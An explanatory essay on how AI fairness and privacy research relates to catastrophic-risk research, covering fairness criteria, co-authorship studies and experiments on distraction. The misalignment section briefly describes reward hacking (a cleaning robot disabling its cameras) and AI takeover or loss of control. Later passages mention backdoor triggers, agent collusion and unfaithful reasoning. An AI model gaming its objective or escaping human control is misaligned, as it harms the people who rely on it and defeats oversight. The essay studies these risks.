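# AI fairness, bias and privacy research and catastrophic-risk research: where they overlap, where they part, and which interventions serve both

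## What fairness, privacy and catastrophic-risk research study

The harms that researchers attribute to AI range from a wrongly refused loan to the end of human civilisation, and separate research traditions study each end of that range. Fairness research studies AI systems that treat people or groups unjustly, such as a hiring program that passes over qualified women. Alongside it, privacy research studies how AI systems expose or exploit personal information. Catastrophic-risk research studies how AI could cause mass death, the collapse of civilisation or the permanent loss of human control, whether through human misuse or the system's own behaviour.

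Most fairness and privacy researchers belong to a community called AI ethics, and most catastrophic-risk researchers belong to one called AI safety. In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, Häggström (2026) roughly defines AI ethics as dealing with the incremental effects of present-day AI, and AI safety as dealing with the transformative consequences of future AI, including existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final). Both terms are imprecise, as he notes. Much safety research concerns fairly small accidents, and some of the harms that worry ethics researchers, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, are large.

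### Bias and two fairness criteria

In this research, bias means a consistent skew in a system's data, outputs or errors that disadvantages some group of people. Measuring it requires a standard of equal treatment, and researchers have proposed dozens. The two that matter most here are equal selection rates and equal error rates.

Suppose a college uses a classifier, a program that sorts applicants into "accept" and "reject". It receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and 50 applicants in Group 1 and 20 in Group 2 are qualified. The classifier has equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, if it accepts the same share of each group. If $\hat Y = 1$ stands for acceptance and $A$ for the applicant's group, then $\Pr\{\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a\}$ must be the same for every group $a$.

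*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal error rates, or equalized odds, as a replacement. The classifier must accept the same share of qualified applicants from each group and wrongly accept the same share of unqualified applicants from each group. If $Y$ is whether the applicant really is qualified, $\Pr\{\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a, Y = y\}$ must be the same for every group $a$, both when $y = 1$ and when $y = 0$.

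The table works through three classifiers for these 200 applicants.

| Classifier | Accepts from Group 1 | Accepts from Group 2 | Selection rates | Error rates | Qualified share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 qualified | 20 qualified | 50% and 20% | equal (no errors) | 100% and 100% |
| Same 70 places, equal selection | 35 qualified | 20 qualified, 15 unqualified | 35% and 35% | unequal | 100% and 57% |
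| Imperfect, equal errors | 40 qualified, 10 unqualified | 16 qualified, 16 unqualified | 50% and 32% | equal | 80% and 50% |

The perfect classifier makes no mistakes, so its error rates are equal for both groups, but it accepts 50% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2. To accept both groups at the same rate and still fill 70 places, the college would have to turn away 15 qualified applicants from Group 1 and admit 15 unqualified ones from Group 2. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw in demographic parity, since a perfectly accurate prediction can hardly count as discrimination. They also point out that a careless decision-maker can satisfy demographic parity by choosing well in one group and more or less at random in the other.

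But their argument depends on how good the label is. If "qualified" means "a past admissions officer gave this person a high rating", and past officers were prejudiced, a perfect predictor of the label reproduces the prejudice and passes the equal-error test. Equal selection rates do not depend on the label, which is one reason people still use them as a test. American employment regulators use a looser version, the four-fifths rule. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) quotes the rule, which says that the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group, compared with 40% for the perfect classifier above.

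Real classifiers make errors, and this creates another conflict. The classifier in the table's last row accepts 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in both groups. Its error rates are equal, but an accepted applicant from Group 1 is qualified four times out of five, and one from Group 2 only half the time. Anyone who knew this would have a reason to treat the two applicants differently. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that the conflict is general, using three fairness conditions for risk scores. The first is calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same real frequency of the predicted property in each group. The second is that people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who lack it do too. All three can hold together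 only if prediction is perfect or the property is equally common in both groups. They can hold approximately only if one of those two exceptions is approximately true.

The theorem explains a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. As Kleinberg and colleagues observe, the two sides were measuring different conditions, and both could be right. Which condition to relax is a moral and legal choice that the theorem does not settle, so an instruction to "reduce bias" is incomplete unless it names the fairness criterion.

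### Privacy harms

Deleting the column for race or sex from the data, which Hardt and colleagues call "fairness through unawareness", seldom prevents discrimination, because the other columns together carry the same information. A visit to one website reveals almost nothing about a visitor's sex, but a whole browsing history allows a fairly accurate guess. Such inference is also a privacy harm in itself, because it can reveal a trait, such as an illness or a sexual orientation, that a person has never disclosed to anyone.

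A language model learns from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, and can memorise some passages nearly word for word, including names, addresses and telephone numbers. A user who finds the right prompt can extract them. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a trained model, is the best-known formal defence.

The third privacy harm is surveillance. Cameras with face recognition let a government or company follow people through public space, which would once have been too expensive. This can happen without any data leaking or any hidden trait being inferred. Fairness and privacy can conflict here, because a face-recognition system that works equally well on every group meets the equal-error standard but is also a better tool for tracking all of them.

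### Catastrophic harms

Catastrophic-risk researchers study outcomes on another scale, some of which begin with a person who wants to do harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped produce, includes biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks in this category. It reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in actual cyberattacks. The law blog Inside Privacy, in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, draws a caveat from the same report: it is less clear how much the weapons-related capabilities add to the real danger,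 since building such a weapon also involves practical obstacles.

Misuse can happen even when an AI system works properly and does exactly what its user asked, whereas misalignment means that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Two standard examples of misalignment come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own cameras, and a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room might knock over a vase on the way because its objective doesn't mention vases. In both cases the robot optimises the objective it was given, but that objective doesn't capture what the designer wanted.

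A robot that hides dirt is misaligned but mostly harmless. Takeover is the extreme case of the same worry, in which AI systems gain lasting power over people against their will. This would require systems capable enough to win that power and to keep it when people try to take it back. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the report's related category, loss of control, as a hypothesised risk in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. Researchers can look for misalignment in existing systems, but they have to argue about how likely takeover is. Much of the disagreement between the two research communities is about how far evidence of misalignment supports the takeover scenario.

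### How two communities formed

Catastrophic-risk research began as philosophy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end human history, and to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where money and effort do the most good. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a founding document of the field, turned these concerns into a research programme for machine-learning engineers, with five problems and proposed experiments. Amodei and colleagues wrote that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence. They also listed privacy, fairness and abuse as related problems and expected "fruitful intersection" with their own.

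Fairness researchers got their own venues two years later. The conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, now called FAccT, first met in February 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) dates a sister conference, AIES, to the same year. AI safety had no equivalent, and much of its latest research appeared in preprints and on blogs. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), presented at the first FAccT meeting, contains one of the field's best-known results. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They also found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two standard collections of test photographs, so a developer relying on them could easily have missed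 the problem.

The fields also had different intellectual backgrounds. Fairness researchers drew on critical theory and the social study of science. While safety researchers traced a system's failures to badly specified objectives, fairness researchers tended to trace them to institutions that had built existing inequities into the system. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth co-author applied the fairness outlook to large language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The title refers to their view that such a model strings words together by probability, without understanding. They warned, among other things, that describing these models as if they had minds misleads the public.

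The disagreement became open in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, which Daily Nous reproduced in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked whether humanity should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and risk losing control of its civilisation. It cited *Stochastic Parrots* in support. Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors replied within days in a statement posted by DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute. They called the digital minds imaginary and named harms the letter had omitted, including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft" and a flood of synthetic media. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), that ignoring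 active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Their broader objection was that concern about extinction draws attention away from present victims.

In May, the other side restated its case in a one-sentence statement, signed by more than 350 researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi 2023). Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, credit the exchange over the pause letter with drawing wider attention to the tension between the two communities, but they think the resulting picture of two camps is largely false. Though it criticized the letter, DAIR endorsed its call for watermarks on synthetic media and its claim that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI. Roytburg and Miller go further and count broad support for the moratorium as evidence of common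 ground, which is hard to reconcile with DAIR's reply.

### Four ways the two kinds of work can connect

"Overlap" between fairness work and catastrophic-risk work can mean several things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging communities, bridging worldviews and bridging problems. They favour bridging problems, having found concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in both literatures. But two papers can both concern transparency without either containing a technique that would help the other's readers. A stricter test is whether a shared intervention exists, meaning a technique, rule or institution that measurably reduces both a fairness or privacy harm and a catastrophic risk. Four connections could make such an intervention possible, or make work on one harm useful against the other: the same technical cause, the same method, the same institution,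 or one harm helping to cause the other.

The same technical flaw can cause an injustice in one setting and an accident in another. Machine-learning systems often make confident errors on inputs unlike their training data. Amodei and colleagues mention speech recognition, which transcribed accented speech badly after training on small datasets and was usually overconfident about its wrong answers. This is a fairness harm to speakers with that accent. The same flaw is a safety problem when a robot applies habits learned in an office to a factory floor. The two problems may still need different fixes. More recordings of accented speech would help the speakers but not the factory, whereas a general method for detecting unfamiliar inputs could help both.

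Fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers can use the same method even when the problems they study have different causes. Interpretability research, which tries to find out what a model represents and computes internally, might reveal that a lending model has reconstructed applicants' race, or that a more capable model is concealing something from its operators. Roytburg and Miller pair it with the ethics community's transparency research, since both address the opacity of models. The match is loose, because transparency researchers want explanations that a rejected applicant can understand, while safety researchers want to inspect a model's mechanisms, and a tool can be useful for one purpose and useless for the other. Whether a method that finds bias can also find deception has to be tested by experiment.

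Institutions can combine the two kinds of work even when there is no technical link between them. The DAIR reply demanded that companies document their training data and model designs, while the pause letter called for powerful systems to be built only once there was confidence that their risks would be manageable. One regulator with legal access to companies' models could pursue both aims. Bristow and colleagues recommend organisations like this, with different teams responsible for different concerns. Whether an institution covers both depends on its scope, which can change. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias and privacy, but for 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left bias and privacy to other assessments.

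The fourth possibility is that one harm helps to cause the other. The everyday harm is then a risk factor, a condition that is not itself a catastrophe but makes one more likely or harder to respond to. For example, synthetic media might erode trust in public information so far that people ignore a government's warnings about an engineered disease. This claim is stronger than the other three because it implies that reducing the everyday harm by any means lowers the risk of catastrophe. When two harms share only a cause, a method or an institution, a fairer lending model does nothing in itself to prevent a catastrophe, and any benefit comes from the technique or the regulator behind it. The stronger claim also needs more evidence, because every step from the everyday harm to the catastrophe has to hold, and no one has observed the last step.

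## How separate the two research communities are in print

A few prominent people did most of the public arguing over the pause letter. Two recent studies measured the divide using publication records, which cover thousands of less prominent researchers. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship and concluded that the two communities are deeply insular. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what the papers are about and found a good deal of common ground. Both conclusions can be true, though the evidence for insularity is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

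### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the venues cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact" and "predictive policing", and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety list matched 41.3% of the papers that weren't about safety, and the ethics list matched 56% of those that weren't about ethics. Because of these errors, they used a language model to classify whether each remaining paper was mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442.

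Roytburg and Miller labelled each paper by its keywords. A paper that matched $s$ safety keywords and $e$ ethics keywords scored $s/(s+e)$. A score of 1 meant a pure safety paper, 0 a pure ethics paper, and anything in between a mixed one. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. They also scored each author in the same way from all of that author's papers, dropped everyone with only one paper, and drew a network of the remaining 4,564 people, linking any two who had written a paper together.

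Homophily is the share of collaborations that join people with the same label. Suppose a small network has ten collaborations, of which five are between safety researchers, three are between ethics researchers and two are between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Its homophily is 8/10, or 80%. The figure for each community is lower because a mixed collaboration counts once in the overall figure but also counts against both communities. Safety researchers take part in seven collaborations, five of them with each other (71%), and ethics researchers take part in five, three of them with each other (60%).

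In the real network, homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. With two groups of roughly equal size, choosing partners at random would produce about 50%, so the difference from chance looks large.

However, it is unclear how the calculation treated the mixed authors, who make up 51.0% of the network. The three percentages fit together exactly if every collaboration is one of the three kinds in the toy example, none of which includes mixed authors. The calculation therefore seems either to have ignored mixed authors' ties or to have assigned each mixed author to a side. By the stated rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, because it would have made at least one of them mixed. Every tie across the divide must therefore involve a mixed author. Roytburg and Miller describe four in five collaborations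 as between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which is hard to accept for a network in which half the authors are mixed.

The method also builds in some homophily. Co-authors get their labels partly from the papers they share, so a safety paper with five authors adds ten ties to the network and makes all five more likely to be labelled as safety researchers. Even researchers who moved freely between subjects would look somewhat segregated by this measure. Comparing the result with randomly shuffled labels does not correct for this, because shuffling breaks the link between people's labels and the papers that produced them.

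The safety keywords can also overstate the overlap between the fields. They include "testing", "validation" and "honesty", so an ordinary fairness paper whose abstract mentions validation counts as mixed. Some of the 51.0% may have had no real contact with the other field.

### How far apart the authors are

Even within one field, most pairs of researchers have never written a paper together, so Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-authorship steps between researchers. A co-author is one step away, a co-author's co-author is two, and so on. The table gives the share of author pairs connected within a given number of steps.

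| Steps allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

In the real network, 16.9% of cross-community pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the community labels were randomly shuffled. Roytburg and Miller take this shortfall as confirmation of the schism. But only 15.0% of ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, so an ethics researcher was more likely to have a route that short to a given safety researcher than to a given colleague in ethics. Much of the apparent distance between the communities therefore reflects how loosely connected ethics researchers are to one another. The average for pairs within one community was also below the shuffled figure, at 19.3%, so about half of the shortfall is not specific to cross-community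 pairs. By seven steps, the difference between cross-community pairs and the within-community average was no longer statistically significant.

The two communities are most clearly separated at three steps, where cross-community pairs are rarest. This distance also matters most in practice, because people hear about unpublished work from their collaborators and their collaborators' collaborators, and seldom from someone five steps away.

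### Whether a few authors carry the contact

Roytburg and Miller claim that the contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a small elite. They ranked authors by their number of connections and found the shortest path between each safety author and each ethics author. The top 5%, roughly 230 people, were on 88.1% of those paths, and the top 1% were on 58.0%. (Their abstract attributes the connections to 5% "of papers", but the table behind the claim counts authors.)

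Their own control undermines the claim. When they shuffled the labels at random, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the paths and the top 5% on 86.4%, which is 1.7 percentage points below the real figure for the top 5%. That difference is statistically significant but small. Prolific authors with many collaborators are on most short paths between any two people in this network, so they would connect almost any two groups drawn from it. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of co-authorship in 200 papers, found a similar pattern within AI safety alone, where a small group of people with several affiliations keeps the network connected.

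Roytburg and Miller also tested the effect of removing the best-connected authors. After they removed 100, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero, which they read as a sign of fragility, but it also fell to zero with shuffled labels. Stronger evidence for their reading is that removing the 200 best-connected authors raised overall homophily from 83.1% to 89.7%, and homophily among ethics researchers from 68.2% to 82.4%. Well-connected people seem to work across the divide more often than others, so losing them would leave the two communities more segregated.

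### What the two literatures study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers (3,550 in the version of March 2026). Their ethics collection is the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018, which contain 1,775 papers. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they started with an earlier set of peer-reviewed work and added papers, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 safety papers.

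They then listed risks and mitigations for each field, including 60 specific risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of the two authors read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned up to three categories, first from the paper's own field and then from both fields combined. An overlap appears when, for example, an ethics paper receives a category from the safety list. They highlight seven risks that both fields study, though usually with different questions.

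| Shared risk | What ethics papers tend to study | What safety papers tend to study |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can interpret | Missing or unusable explanations of automated decisions | Internal mechanisms, in order to monitor and control a model |
| Misspecified requirements and capabilities | Failed communication between people and systems, and bias that emerges in use | Objectives that designers specified wrongly |
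| Poor benchmarks and reproducibility | Whether tests capture fair outcomes | Whether tests capture weak performance, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities |
| Inadequate governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability over a system's life |
| Opaque training data | Where data came from, copyright, and illegal or abusive content | How data affects capabilities, memorisation and generalisation |
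| Data that differs from the training data | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, prompts that defeat safeguards | Prompts that defeat safeguards, and misuse of openly released models |

The two fields' mitigations also overlap. Both fields try to learn human values and preferences and build them into systems, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call perhaps the most striking overlap. Both also work on defences against misuse, audits and risk assessments, the mathematics behind AI systems, better interaction between people and AI, methods for explaining models, and privacy techniques such as differential privacy and machine unlearning. These categories are loose, however. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list machine unlearning as exclusive to safety and, a few pages later, as shared by both fields.

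Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Only the ethics papers deal much with racial disparity, facial recognition, algorithmic management of workers, data collected without consent, or automated decisions that people have no way to contest. One of their distinctive methods is to involve affected people in design. Only the safety papers deal much with catastrophic risk, hidden triggers planted in a model, collusion between AI agents, systems that improve themselves, or a chain of thought that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Safety researchers are also almost alone in tracing a model's internal circuits and in imagining the world after human-level AI.

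The wording of the two literatures has become more similar. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program that turns each paper's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the similarity between ethics and safety papers for each year. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they found that the average was rising, but cautioned that AI writing tools may account for part of the increase, since these tools can make papers on different subjects read more alike.

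### How topics can converge while authors stay apart

Two research communities can study the same topics without sharing authors or knowing about each other's work. A paper on accented speech and a paper on factory robots can both count under the same risk, data that differs from the training data, even if the two teams share no collaborators, datasets or references. Both fields have also had to respond to the spread of language models, which helps explain why both now publish on prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

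Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured mutual awareness directly by having a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly it discusses the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it combines the concerns of both. They counted 3 and 4 as high and 1 and 2 as low, so the two scores together give four modes of engagement.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
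|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

In compartmentalised coexistence, researchers place the two sets of concerns side by side without working through how they interact, with one team handling fairness and another handling alignment. In critical bridging, they set out their disagreements and build something together anyway. In radical confrontation, they reject the other field's framing, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control of AI assume that deployed systems work much better than they do.

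The 95.4% figure is less damning than it seems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but their scoring gives a paper on a model's circuits that had no reason to mention fairness the same low marks as a paper that refused to engage. The scores are also rough. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the scoring model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the higher figures do not come from an independent check.

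Few papers in either field engage closely with the other. Radical confrontation is more common in ethics papers (1.48%, against 0.34% of safety papers), while critical bridging is more common in safety papers (2.14%, against 1.19% of ethics papers). Safety papers are also more likely to mention the other field (40% against 25%), though seldom in any depth.

Papers that engage with the other field are more likely to discuss values. Moral reasoning is a subject of 30.5% of these bridging papers but only 9.9% of the disengaged ones. Technical robustness, meaning whether a model withstands attacks and unusual inputs, is a subject of 20.2% of the disengaged papers and none of the 59 bridging papers. Most of the technical overlap therefore seems to consist of people working on related problems without discussing each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this leads researchers in one field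 to rediscover what those in the other already know.

Some connections between the two fields come from individual authors rather than joint teams. In Roytburg and Miller's second network, papers are linked when they share an author. Homophily was lower there, at 71.2%, and only 46.5% of the links from safety papers went to other safety papers. One person who publishes on both subjects links all of their safety papers to all of their ethics papers, even if their colleagues in the two fields never work together.

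### How the choice of papers shapes the result

All these figures depend on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and put robustness and explanation methods for narrow or deployed models in a separate category, which left 2,182 safety papers. Of these, only 11% mention direct harms to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and eight mention race. But Silva and Oduro had their language model give each paper one main category, so no paper could count as both safety and ethics. A broader definition of safety can remove the divide. *AI safety* (2020), a quantitative survey of the field's growth, counted AI ethics among the fastest-growing parts of AI safety.

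The choice of venues has a similar effect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count everything at FAccT and AIES as ethics, so a safety researcher who presents a paper on defeating safeguards at AIES creates an apparent overlap between the fields, even if no one in ethics has studied the subject. They also have not compared their coding of risks and mitigations with an independent reader's. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, which carry much of the newest safety research, and their 2025 figures omit two of the largest machine-learning conferences, whose proceedings were not yet available.

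Neither study traces citations between the fields. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because citations are a noisy sign of influence, and they accept that their results measure social separation rather than an absence of shared ideas. Citations would help show whether either field uses the other's results, but they would need careful reading. The pause letter's citation of *Stochastic Parrots*, for example, was unwelcome. Both studies also leave out discussion on the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where safety researchers debate ideas that may never become papers.

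Roytburg and Miller say separate funding streams help sustain the divide, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that money, lobbying and geopolitical interests may be the main causes of outright confrontation. Neither study includes data on who paid for the research, so these explanations remain untested.

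## Whether concern about one kind of harm crowds out the other

Critics of the pause letter argued that talk of extinction diverts attention from people AI already harms. If they are right, fairness research and catastrophic-risk research compete for attention even when they share techniques.

### The distraction argument and its converse

People who think concern about one kind of harm crowds out the other point to limited resources. A foundation has a fixed budget, and a legislature may have time for only one AI bill in a session. If the legislature spends that session on licences for models more powerful than any yet built, a company that sells biased hiring software faces no new rules. Buolamwini has argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts both money and legislative attention from the existing ones. People also take cues from one another about what matters,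 so a dramatic risk can get far more attention than its advocates asked for.

The critics also argue that a company loses little by agreeing that some future system might be dangerous, because a rule about future systems costs it nothing this year and the warning makes its technology sound powerful. Admitting that its current product discriminates, they say, would invite lawsuits. The editors of *Nature* took the critics' side in a 2023 editorial, writing that "[f]earmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial).

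The UK House of Lords also warned against being distracted by apocalyptic fears, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It called these fears exaggerated, though it did not rule out catastrophe. It wanted policymakers to address the near-term dangers of cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. None of these is discrimination, so a government can shift its attention from remote risks to immediate ones and still neglect fairness.

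*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then draw effort away from present harms. The first step may have the causation backwards, since ChatGPT could have brought in the investment, and the faster development that followed could have made more people worry about extinction. The second step is doubtful because companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

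Some people who worry about catastrophe make the converse complaint. Yudkowsky has objected that small modern issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. One version of the complaint is that a funder who thinks bias is the real problem with AI will pay to remove the bias, and developers can then keep building more dangerous systems that no longer show it. Another is that American officials came to associate the word "safety" with disputes over bias, and that those who dislike one side of those disputes stopped listening to warnings about catastrophe too.

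Both complaints combine three claims, each of which could be true without the others. When one harm gets more attention, the public may worry less about the other, lawmakers may do less about it, or funders may spend less on it. Only the claim about the public has been tested in a large experiment.

### What people worry about after reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second that May, and 4,800 Americans for the third in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group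 read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read the stories should give these harms lower ratings. The table shows how reading the stories changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

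| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction stories made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause existential harm. In the first study, the stories also raised ratings for immediate harm, when distraction would have lowered them. In the third study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

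One result fits the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce it. Its estimate of +0.11 (p = 0.45) implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of more than about a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale looks unlikely. Still, the "do not distract" in the paper's title is a little stronger than these mixed results support. In a University of Zurich press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

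The design has other limits. Because the control group read nothing, the rise in concern about immediate harms could come from reading any bad news about AI. The experiments also measured the effect of a few minutes' reading, whereas the distraction argument is about years of news coverage. Finally, the paper tested whether extinction stories reduce concern about present harms, but not whether stories about bias make people worry less about extinction.

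### Which warnings move people to act

People who rate harms one at a time can rate them all highly, but a campaigner has to choose which to emphasize. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) made people choose between messages. It surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked for the most and least compelling. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

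Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk messages did slightly better among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked them fourth of the six.

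This is weak evidence that people prefer the concerns of fairness researchers to those of catastrophic-risk researchers. None of the themes covered biased decisions or privacy, and the closest one, inequality, also did badly. Weapons of mass destruction, which are a catastrophic risk, did better than inequality. Messages seem to do better when people can imagine the harm happening to them or their families, which is also how Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result. The test measured which messages people said would move them and did not require them to sign anything.

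Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce the risk of extinction, and they propose campaigning on jobs and children because that could create demand for rules that also make catastrophe less likely. In their data, Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the UK's AI summit of 2023. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting suicides linked to chatbots. If that pattern holds, concern about a present harm can increase support for regulating AI in general, and the two causes need not compete for the public's attention.

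### What legislators and funders did

Survey participants don't have to divide limited time or money between causes, but institutions do. A legislative committee has to decide which bill gets a hearing while ministers and lobbyists press for their own priorities, and a foundation that makes one grant has less left for the next. Public opinion may not have much influence on these choices. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. They also cite research showing that elites and institutions, more than voters, decide policy on issues the public ranks low. People could therefore keep worrying about bias while their representatives stop working on it.

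*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also reports the opposing view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented social, political and environmental harms.

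The events of 2023 provide a rough test, because interest in extinction risk rose sharply that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the dangers of the most capable models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The UK's AI Safety Summit, held days later, is better evidence for the distraction argument. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

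The Ford Foundation gave two organisations that work on present harms more money per year after that spring than before. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, rose from $0.57 million over five years in 2021 to $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, or from about $0.11 million to $0.44 million a year. Its support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $0.33 million to $0.55 million a year over the same period. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over how many years. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were also more common after the extinction warnings than in the months before.

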